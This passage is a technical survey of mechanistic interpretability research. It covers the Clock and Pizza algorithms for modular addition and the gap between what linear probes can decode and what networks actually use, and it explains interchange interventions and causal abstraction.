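*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the score of the right answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided that average by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts, and near 1 if the difference is irrelevant. They treat this measure as decisive for identifying a Pizza.

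The table's last row comes from *circle isolation*, which keeps only selected principal components of the embedding matrix, usually the two that form one circle, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall and dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts when the points for a and b are nearly opposite. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Circle isolation provides better evidence than the other two measures because it tests the Pizza's prediction of which inputs should fail after a particular change to the network.

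Isolating a circle also allows a direct test of the two score formulas. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is not partial support for the Clock, because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a model that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

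The same calculation suggests that the earlier network was probably not a pure Pizza. Nanda and colleagues, who didn't have this alternative in mind, found that waves in a + b alone explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each MLP direction, where a pure Pizza would give about 81%. Their ablations are less informative here. Keeping only the waves in a + b improved the loss, but it could do the same for a Pizza network by removing the factor that weakens some scores.

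Model A's embedding also contained three circles that it barely used. Each was a companion to one of the main circles, arranged so that numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle were close together on the companion. That would compensate for the Pizza's weakness, but removing all three lowered the trained model's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions help early in training but later lose that role. They are as visible in a principal component plot as the circles the model relies on.

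The most complete evidence for the Pizza comes from another network, which has two hidden layers and no attention. Zhong and colleagues followed its weights from input to output. Each hidden unit was used for only one circle, and 44 units were used for the first. For an input at angle t, the combined contribution of these 44 units to one output direction was close to 8cos(2t + 2), a cosine of twice the angle plus a fixed shift. The second hidden layer's ReLU had almost no effect, and removing it slightly improved the loss.

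### Networks in between

Architecture does not fully determine which of the two algorithms a transformer learns. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. A higher share of ordinary attention made the Clock more likely, and wider networks needed a higher share before they learned it. After several attempts, they also found a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention that was a Pizza on both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In another run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded, so the label can depend on when training stops.

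Some networks may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the odd shapes come from plotting pairs of components with different frequencies, but the test did not depend on how components were paired, so mismatched pairs can't explain all the failures.

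### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that all these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A network could add modulo 91 by working out both remainders of the sum and picking the only number that fits them.

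The paper first hypothesized that networks do exactly this, but they often learned only one frequency that matched a factor of the modulus, along with others that didn't. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use. The revised account therefore replaces exact remainders with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly. At frequency 15 modulo 59, a wave repeats about every 3.93 steps, so a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. Each frequency scores some candidate answers higher than others, and adding the scores singles out the answer that scores well at every frequency.

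This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. The paper uses a simplified model in which the frequencies are random and equally strong. It estimates that, for modulus n, slightly more than ln n frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer scores clearly higher than every other answer. For n = 59, ln n is about 4. In trained networks of several types, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

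The evidence that networks imitate the theorem itself is mixed. Networks trained modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, favoured frequencies that gave exact remainders. But in 100,000 networks trained modulo 91 and modulo 89, which is prime, the frequencies were about equally common with either modulus. Without exact remainders, the account is close to step 4 of the trigonometric algorithm, where waves of different frequencies reinforce each other only at the right answer.

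The paper's abstract algorithm is also compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza. The paper compares it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with different data structures, and says that Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features in very different ways. On this view, Zhong and colleagues found a real difference in how networks implement the algorithm.

The paper's more specific claim about neurons does challenge the Clock. It finds that before the ReLU, nearly every first-layer neuron is well described by

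cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. This "simple neuron" adds a wave in a to a wave in b and contains no product. It held even in transformers with ordinary attention. The fits by Nanda and colleagues that did contain products were to values after the ReLU, so both descriptions of the neurons can be correct.

### A disc in both models

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) and argued that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded the original Models A and B, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and applied PCA to each group's pre-ReLU values over all 3,481 input pairs.

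The algorithms would produce different shapes here. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and the points would form a circle. If it had only added the embeddings, the points would fill a disc. In both models the points filled a disc, and two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In MLP-Concat, a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the first four components each explained about 25% of the variance.

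The simple-neuron formula explains both shapes. If the two shifts are equal, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = [cos(wa) + cos(wb)]cos φ − [sin(wa) + sin(wb)]sin φ.

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the two numbers in square brackets. Those are the coordinates of the sum of the two embedded points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts differ, the group needs four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). They give the positions of a and b on two separate circles, which together make a torus.

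Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these are almost surely the only two possibilities, so the Clock's circle can't appear at this stage. But the proof excludes the Clock by assumption, because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products, and the Clock needs products. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the simple-neuron formula.

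They trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's shifts are equal, this pair should have a = b. Most of the pairs lay on or near the line a = b in both types of transformer, but they were spread widely in MLP-Concat. The distance between the two transformer types' distributions was about 0.03, where 0 means identical, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from MLP-Concat's distribution.

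They also used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. These are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Across 100 training runs for each network with one, two or three hidden layers, the first layer of both transformers usually formed a disc, and later layers formed a disc or a circle. The method can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc, and manual checks suggested that it had done so for the output scores.

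These results show that ordinary and constant attention usually lead to much more similar first layers than the Clock and Pizza labels suggest, but not that the two are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers, the two types of transformer were 0.78 apart, which they classify as a very strong difference. The measure separated the two groups, though not every pair of networks. The researchers also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a product term as well as the sum. Their networks had different training settings from the original ones, and Zhong and colleagues had found that such choices can affect which algorithm a network learns.

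Model B is the hardest case to explain. If its MLP received exactly a disc and its neurons had no bias terms, every neuron's value would be proportional to the midpoint's distance from the centre. ReLU would preserve that proportion, so the MLP's contribution to the scores would include the Pizza factor. But Zhong and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance of 0.85 on this model, and its accuracy did not vary with a − b even after circle isolation. Either something else in the network, such as the biases, compensates for the factor, or the remaining variance of less than 1% contains product terms that the output depends on.

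The 99% figure can't rule out the second explanation, since PCA ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the answer. A direct test would project Model B's neurons onto the disc, run the rest of the network, and check whether the scores begin to depend on a − b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports a related test on newly trained transformers. Replacing their first-layer neurons with simple waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings. But a Pizza model with several circles can also be fully accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the product terms contributed.

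### When two procedures count as one algorithm

An experiment could answer the question about Model B. But part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on all the measurements, because that part is about how different two procedures must be to count as different algorithms.

A better analysis can remove an apparent difference between algorithms without changing the definition of "algorithm". Researchers had thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used a less interpretable algorithm than those trained on addition, because their embeddings seemed to contain every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the researchers had put the numbers. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the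 third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, and its embeddings contain only a few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

The description that unites the disc and the torus is much broader. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks "factor the same torus-to-circle map via different intermediate representations". Every pair of inputs corresponds to a point on a torus and every answer to a point on a circle, so this map is the function the networks compute, and any network that adds correctly from circular embeddings carries out some version of it. If algorithms are distinguished by their intermediate representations, a network with a disc and a network with a torus run different algorithms.

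The Chinese Remainder account is more specific than this map because it excludes a lookup table, which could give the right sums without using waves or approximate cosets. But it doesn't specify how the network forms the waves in a + b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* calls the account an algorithm throughout, but an appendix places it at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system computes.

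The definition of the Pizza is also loose. Zhong and colleagues define it by the factor in its scores rather than by a particular circuit, because they prove that the same factor, without the absolute value, appears in any symmetric linear combination of the embedded waves. Networks that use different sets of absolute values to double the angle are therefore all Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues could have defined the Pizza more narrowly and counted these networks as several algorithms.

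Computer scientists have not found a general rule for deciding when two algorithms are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no way of grouping equivalent programs captures the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm". *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice of grouping "really a subjective decision". A 2025 paper, also titled *When are two algorithms the same?*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function. For neural networks, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is.

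I think whether to treat the Clock and the Pizza as the same algorithm depends on what we want to explain or predict. We can treat them as one to explain why a network needs only a few frequencies, but we have to distinguish them to predict which sums will go wrong when a circle is removed, because the Pizza, unlike the Clock, fails on nearly opposite pairs.

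## Linear probes and the gap between decodable and used

A principal component plot shows the directions along which the representations vary most, so it can miss an intermediate quantity that accounts for little of the variance. A linear probe avoids this problem because the researcher chooses a quantity and trains the probe to predict it. But a probe can succeed even when the network never uses that quantity.

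### How a probe is trained and scored

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activation h at one layer and position, together with the true value y of the chosen quantity. For a numerical quantity, the probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + b,

and least squares chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared error. For categories such as parts of speech, the probe computes Ah + b, where A has one row per category and b is a vector, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities.

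For categories the score on held-out inputs is usually accuracy, and for numbers it is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so R² is 0.75. Predicting 6, 4 and 2 would give −3, which is worse than always guessing the average. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts and trains five probes, testing each one on the part left out of its training.

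A probe can score well on held-out inputs for reasons that have little to do with the network's algorithm:

- The quantity may correlate with the inputs. N/B tends to grow with N, so an activation that contains only N predicts N/B fairly well.
- Random features may already carry it. An untrained network mixes its inputs in many random nonlinear ways, and a weighted sum of enough such mixtures can approximate many functions.
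- The probe may do the computing. If an activation holds a and b separately, a linear probe can read off a + b perfectly, although the network has not added them.
- Later layers may never read it.

A regression on the raw inputs or a probe of an untrained network can expose some of these problems.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) looked for a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks rather than a transformer. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. If "dog" was assigned label 17, it had label 17 in every sentence. Since these labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can predict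 them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5, because it was much better at memorizing the control task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

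Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most important. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can memorize more easily on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. This weakens the case for treating the layer with the best probe score as the place where a network computes something.

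Control tasks have had critics from early on, though Barez and colleagues still describe them in their 2026 review. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike the real one, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as on what the probe can do alone.

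### Amnesic probing

Even a highly selective probe can't show that a network uses the property the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing the property from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour gets worse. They tested BERT, an early transformer language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

Removing the direction a linear probe uses can fail to erase the property it reads. Suppose a property z is either −1 or 1, n is an unrelated number, and two coordinates of the activation are z + n and n. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads z exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Removing the direction (1, −1) from the activation leaves both coordinates equal to z/2 + n, from which another probe can still partly recover z.

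Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its directions until no new probe does better than guessing the most common category. In the example, the second round would erase z completely but also erase n. To check for this kind of damage, they compared this with removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step to see whether that restored its performance.

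In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the study with more precise methods. For a given category, mean projection removes the direction between its average activation and the average activation of the other categories. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), so removing it erases z and keeps n. The table shows how often BERT identified words visible in its input. Before any removal, it did so 94% of the time.

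| Property removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | Iterative | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | Iterative | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | Iterative | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |

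The phrase-start result is the clearest example of information that is decodable but apparently unused. A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer gives 59%), yet erasing the property did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasing them, although six is a small sample.

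"Unused" here means only that BERT's final prediction step didn't use the information. Elazar and colleagues erased it just before that step, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, erasing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

The grammatical relation result carries the opposite risk, of overstating how much BERT uses a property, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in its activations would ruin almost any prediction. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the iterative method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. With mean projection and a related method called LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three. BERT does seem to use these properties, but much less than the original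 figures suggested.

### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers on a task with an obvious candidate algorithm. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Positions count from the right, starting at 0. The answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula suggests a staged algorithm: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the steps give:

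| D | B^D | N/B^D | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The three networks had ten layers each and learned from numbers between 0 and 999 and bases between 2 and 30. Every test question paired a number and a base that had each occurred in training, but never together. The networks answered 99.83% of these questions correctly on average, and two of them made no mistakes.

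Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes at every layer and position to predict the four quantities. They compared the results with a linear regression on N, B and D themselves, and with probes of the same networks before training.

| Quantity | Where it was most readable | R² | R² from N, B and D alone | Largest gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
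| N/B^D | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| N/B^D rounded down | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The last column gives the share of the possible improvement in R² that training achieved, (R²(trained) − R²(untrained)) / (1 − R²(untrained)), at the layer where this share was largest.

The power is readable first, the quotient peaks a little later at the same position, and the answer becomes readable near the end, where the network has to produce it. A linear regression on the raw inputs does much worse. These scores fit a network that follows the formula, but they aren't enough to conclude that it does, because some of the intermediates were nearly as readable in the untrained networks.

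The quotient scores are also less impressive than they look. R² depends mostly on getting the largest values right, and N/B^D is largest when D is 0, where it equals N. For base 10 and every N from 0 to 999, a rule that predicts N when D is 0 and zero otherwise would have an R² of 0.99, even though it ignores the base. The probes also can't show whether the network rounds down, because rounding changes the quotient by less than 1 on a scale up to 999.

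The perfect score for B^D could partly reflect memorization. The probe data contained at most ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of B and D. Cross-validation split the examples at random, so the same combinations occurred in both the training and test sets. If an activation encoded only the combination, a probe might still memorize the value of B^D for each one.

### What the output positions read

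The network produces the answer's two decimal digits at two output positions. If it calculates the quotient at D's position, attention has to move the quotient from there to the output positions. Darade and Thorat tested this by blocking that attention in some layers and leaving everything else intact.

Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 barely affected accuracy, and blocking layers 2 to 9 still left accuracy at 91%. Also blocking layer 1 cut accuracy to 35%, close to the 32% that remained with all layers blocked. Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%, and blocking layers 0 to 2 cut it to 56%. Layer 1 reads what D's position held after layer 0, before the quotient was most readable. This is only weak evidence against the staged algorithm, because the quotient was already highly readable in early layers.

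The patching experiment is stronger evidence. Each trial used a source question and a donor question that differed in only one of N, B and D. Darade and Thorat ran the network on the source question, but whenever an output position attended to D's position, in every layer, they supplied the key and value from the donor run. They left the residual stream at D's position unchanged.

A source with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 has the answer 15. Under the staged algorithm, the output positions would receive the quotient, rounded down to 15, and compute its remainder modulo 16. A donor with N = 100 would supply a quotient of 6, so the answer should change to 6. A donor with the same N but base 10 would supply 25, so the answer should change to 9, the remainder of 25 modulo 16.

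Donors with a different N or B never changed the answer, while donors with a different D always did, and 99.84% of the new answers matched the donor's. The staged algorithm also predicts that changing D will change the answer, so the evidence against it is that donors with a different N or B had no effect. D's position contains information about N and B, but the output positions take only D from it.

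When Darade and Thorat patched only layer 1 with donors that differed in D, 68% of answers became the donor's and 25% stayed the same. The share that switched ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks, so the information about D travels through several layers.

The network could still combine N, B and D somewhere else before they reach the output positions. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a circuit backwards from the output positions. They blocked attention from one position to another, kept the link if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and then repeated the search from the position they had kept. The resulting circuits had 28% of the possible links between positions and still answered 93.40% of the test questions correctly. In all three networks, N, B and D travelled to the output positions by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat found no consistent meeting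 point when they repeated the search with other thresholds.

These circuits are sufficient for most of the network's performance, but there may be others. Blocking one link at a time can miss two redundant routes, because the network still works when either is blocked. The drop of about six percentage points also means the discarded links contributed to performance.

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quantities that made the staged algorithm plausible are not what the output positions read from D's position. They don't claim that the network never carries out the formula, since the output positions may calculate the power, the quotient and the remainder themselves after receiving N, B and D. The study leaves open how they combine these inputs.

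If the model doesn't use the quotient at D's position, the quotient may be readable there as a side effect. All positions pass through the same weights, so a calculation that helps at the output positions may also run at D's position, as Darade and Thorat suggest.

The training setup makes the result less surprising. The training questions presented N, B and D in all six possible orders, and a token can attend only to earlier ones. When D came first, its position had no access to N or B, so the network could not rely on calculating the quotient there. Only the output positions always came after all three. A network trained on one fixed order might do more of the calculation at D's position.

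### Other comparisons of probes and interventions

Interventions can also confirm that a model uses what a probe decodes. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (ICML 2026) took its candidate algorithms from programs in RASP-L, a small language whose operations resemble a transformer's. It studied algorithmic tasks on which trained transformers also succeed with inputs unlike those in training. For several algorithms, linear probes could decode the program's intermediate values from the activations, and interventions showed that the directions the probes found were crucial for accuracy.

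This is better evidence for an algorithm than probe scores alone because it shows that the network depends on those directions. It doesn't show that the network combines the intermediates as the program does. The result may differ from that of the base-digit study partly because the steps of a RASP-L program suit a transformer, while ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B is how a person would write the answer.

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) tested a program from the same family of languages more strictly, by swapping its intermediate values between inputs. The task was to add 1 to a binary number. The program copies each bit, computes a carry that is 1 only if every bit to the right is 1, and flips the bit if the carry is 1. For example, it turns 1011 into 1100 by flipping the last three bits, and leaves the first bit alone because there is a 0 to its right. After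 a swap, the network's output matched the program's prediction 96% to 98% of the time, against 50% by chance, while the predictions of deliberately wrong programs were no better than chance. Lu and colleagues searched for the directions that made the swaps work best instead of using a probe's directions.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a gap like the one in the base-digit study. The two-layer transformers in this study had to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and the distance between pairs of brackets in the nesting structure, but ablating the directions the probes used had little effect. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97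 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the same directions help steer attention towards the right bracket, so we can't conclude that these networks ignore depth and distance. A network may not need a direction at the place where it was ablated but still use it elsewhere.

A probe can also find the wrong directions for a quantity that the network does use. *When and How Long?* (2026) studied language models that calculate the time between calendar dates. A probe recovered the day of the year from one layer almost perfectly, using a sine and a cosine, but removing its directions did not change the models' answers. Removing a different set of four directions from the same layer, chosen for their effect on the output, destroyed performance. The angle between the two sets was no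 smaller than expected for random directions.

The example with z and n shows how a probe's weights can be misleading. The activation varies with z along (1, 0), but the probe's weights are (1, −1), because the second coordinate helps cancel the noise. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a related problem with a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. The features most closely aligned with the probe's weights were often not the ones that drove the language model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen partly by how strongly they were active changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the most closely aligned features.

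### Untrained networks as null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons, a standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions.

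Its demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, it averages each sentence's activations over all tokens, then computes the principal components of these averages. Several components correlate with whether the review is positive at p < 0.05. About one in twenty unrelated components will pass that threshold by chance, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these results.

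The same demonstration includes a probe that predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and the correction doesn't account for this result. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so the average activation contains information about which words occurred. From this, a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review, even though the network has learned nothing.

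*Dead Salmons* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple comparisons.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, such as measuring whether a quantity is decodable and claiming that the network computes it.

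The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what the probe measures and what is concluded from it. Treating the base-digit probe scores as proof of the staged algorithm would also be a mismatch, because a digit can be decodable from a layer without the model using it.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many null models and count how many do at least as well as the trained network. If k out of m null models do, then

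p = (1 + k)/(m + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. At least 19 are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The base-digit study had one untrained copy of each of its three networks. Three null models can't give a p below 0.25, so that baseline is useful as a description but not as a significance test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, using null models that kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The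 embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The coordinates were slightly easier to decode from the trained layers than from the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

A null model that randomizes every weight tests whether training made a quantity more readable, while one that randomizes only the later layers tests whether those layers added anything to the embeddings. Another suggested null model rotates the activations at random. It can test claims about individual neurons, but not a linear probe fitted by least squares, which scores the same before and after a rotation. None of these is as specific as the control in the regression study by Akyürek and colleagues, a network that had nothing to infer from its examples.

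The test can only show whether training made the information easier for a probe to read. A network that fails it may still use the quantity. For example, the trained BERT may well use words like "terrible" to judge a review, even though a probe can also read those words from a random network.

When a probe beats its untrained baseline, that is also limited evidence that the network uses the decoded value, and *Dead Salmons* calls correcting these false positives a low bar. In the base-digit networks, training closed 98% of the gap between the probe's untrained score for B^D and a perfect score. But replacing the base in what the output positions read from the probed position never changed an answer.

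## Interventions that test a whole algorithm, and how they fail

An interchange intervention replaces one intermediate value in a network with the corresponding value from a run on another input, to test whether the answer changes as the candidate algorithm predicts. Repeating this for every intermediate value tests the whole algorithm. This is the most direct test available, but a network can pass it without running the algorithm.

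### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the candidate algorithm first forms s = a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the answer is 6. On a donor input (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If researchers copy the activation that supposedly holds s from the donor run into the first run, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

One successful swap proves little, because a network whose activation held b + c could give the same answer. The swap would bring in 11, and the network would add a from its original input and also answer 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the donor, the algorithm's answer would still be 12, but the network that stored b + c would answer 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

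Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added a and b. If the activation held the two numbers separately and a later layer added all three, the swap would bring in 4 and 5, and the answer would again be 12. The swap would give the expected answer for every pair. If the activation differed between (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), which have the same s, that would be a clue that it holds the numbers separately.

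*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces activations in ways that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is right. If an activation matters only through s, replacing it with the one from the input (0, 3, 8), where s is also 3, should still give 6. The method makes such replacements throughout the network, using activations from random inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the activation is irrelevant. The score is how much of the network's performance remains. Causal scrubbing is therefore good at exposing what the hypothesis left out, while an interchange intervention tests whether a variable has the specific effect it has in the proposed algorithm.

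### Causal abstraction and the alignment map

Causal abstraction turns this test into a general definition. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, in which each variable is a function of earlier ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

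*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by dividing the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for the leftover neurons, and giving each variable's group its own map to that variable's values.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. For example, two neurons might hold h₁ = 3s − 4c and h₂ = 4s + 3c, with the output equal to (7h₂ − h₁)/25 = s + c.

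| | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | −3 | 21 | 6 |
| Donor (4, 5, 6) | 3 | 54 | 15 |
| Swap only h₁ | 3 | 21 | 5.76 |
| Swap only h₂ | −3 | 54 | 15.24 |
| Swap along the direction (3, 4) | 15 | 45 | 12 |

The direction (3, 4) represents s, although neither neuron does so alone. The alignment map rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. Researchers apply the map, swap one variable's coordinates, and apply the inverse map before running the remaining layers.

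*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns this map from data:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Multiply the activations from both runs by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates the space and may also reflect it.
3. Replace the coordinates for one variable with the donor's, undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as well as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
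5. Measure the accuracy on swaps that W was not trained on.

An early success involved a task called hierarchical equality, in which the network sees two pairs of objects and must report whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study found no groups of neurons that matched this algorithm in a trained network, but that rotating its activations was enough to reveal the match.

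DAS trains the map to maximize the same kind of score that later serves as evidence, so a high score may reflect what the search can make the network do rather than what the network does by itself.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the predicted answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

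Suppose the input is 1 and the donor is 5. A patch along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the donor's x, but the third unit, which carries x to the output, still holds 1. The patch moved the activation because the first unit differed between the inputs, and this changed the output only because it also switched on the second unit.

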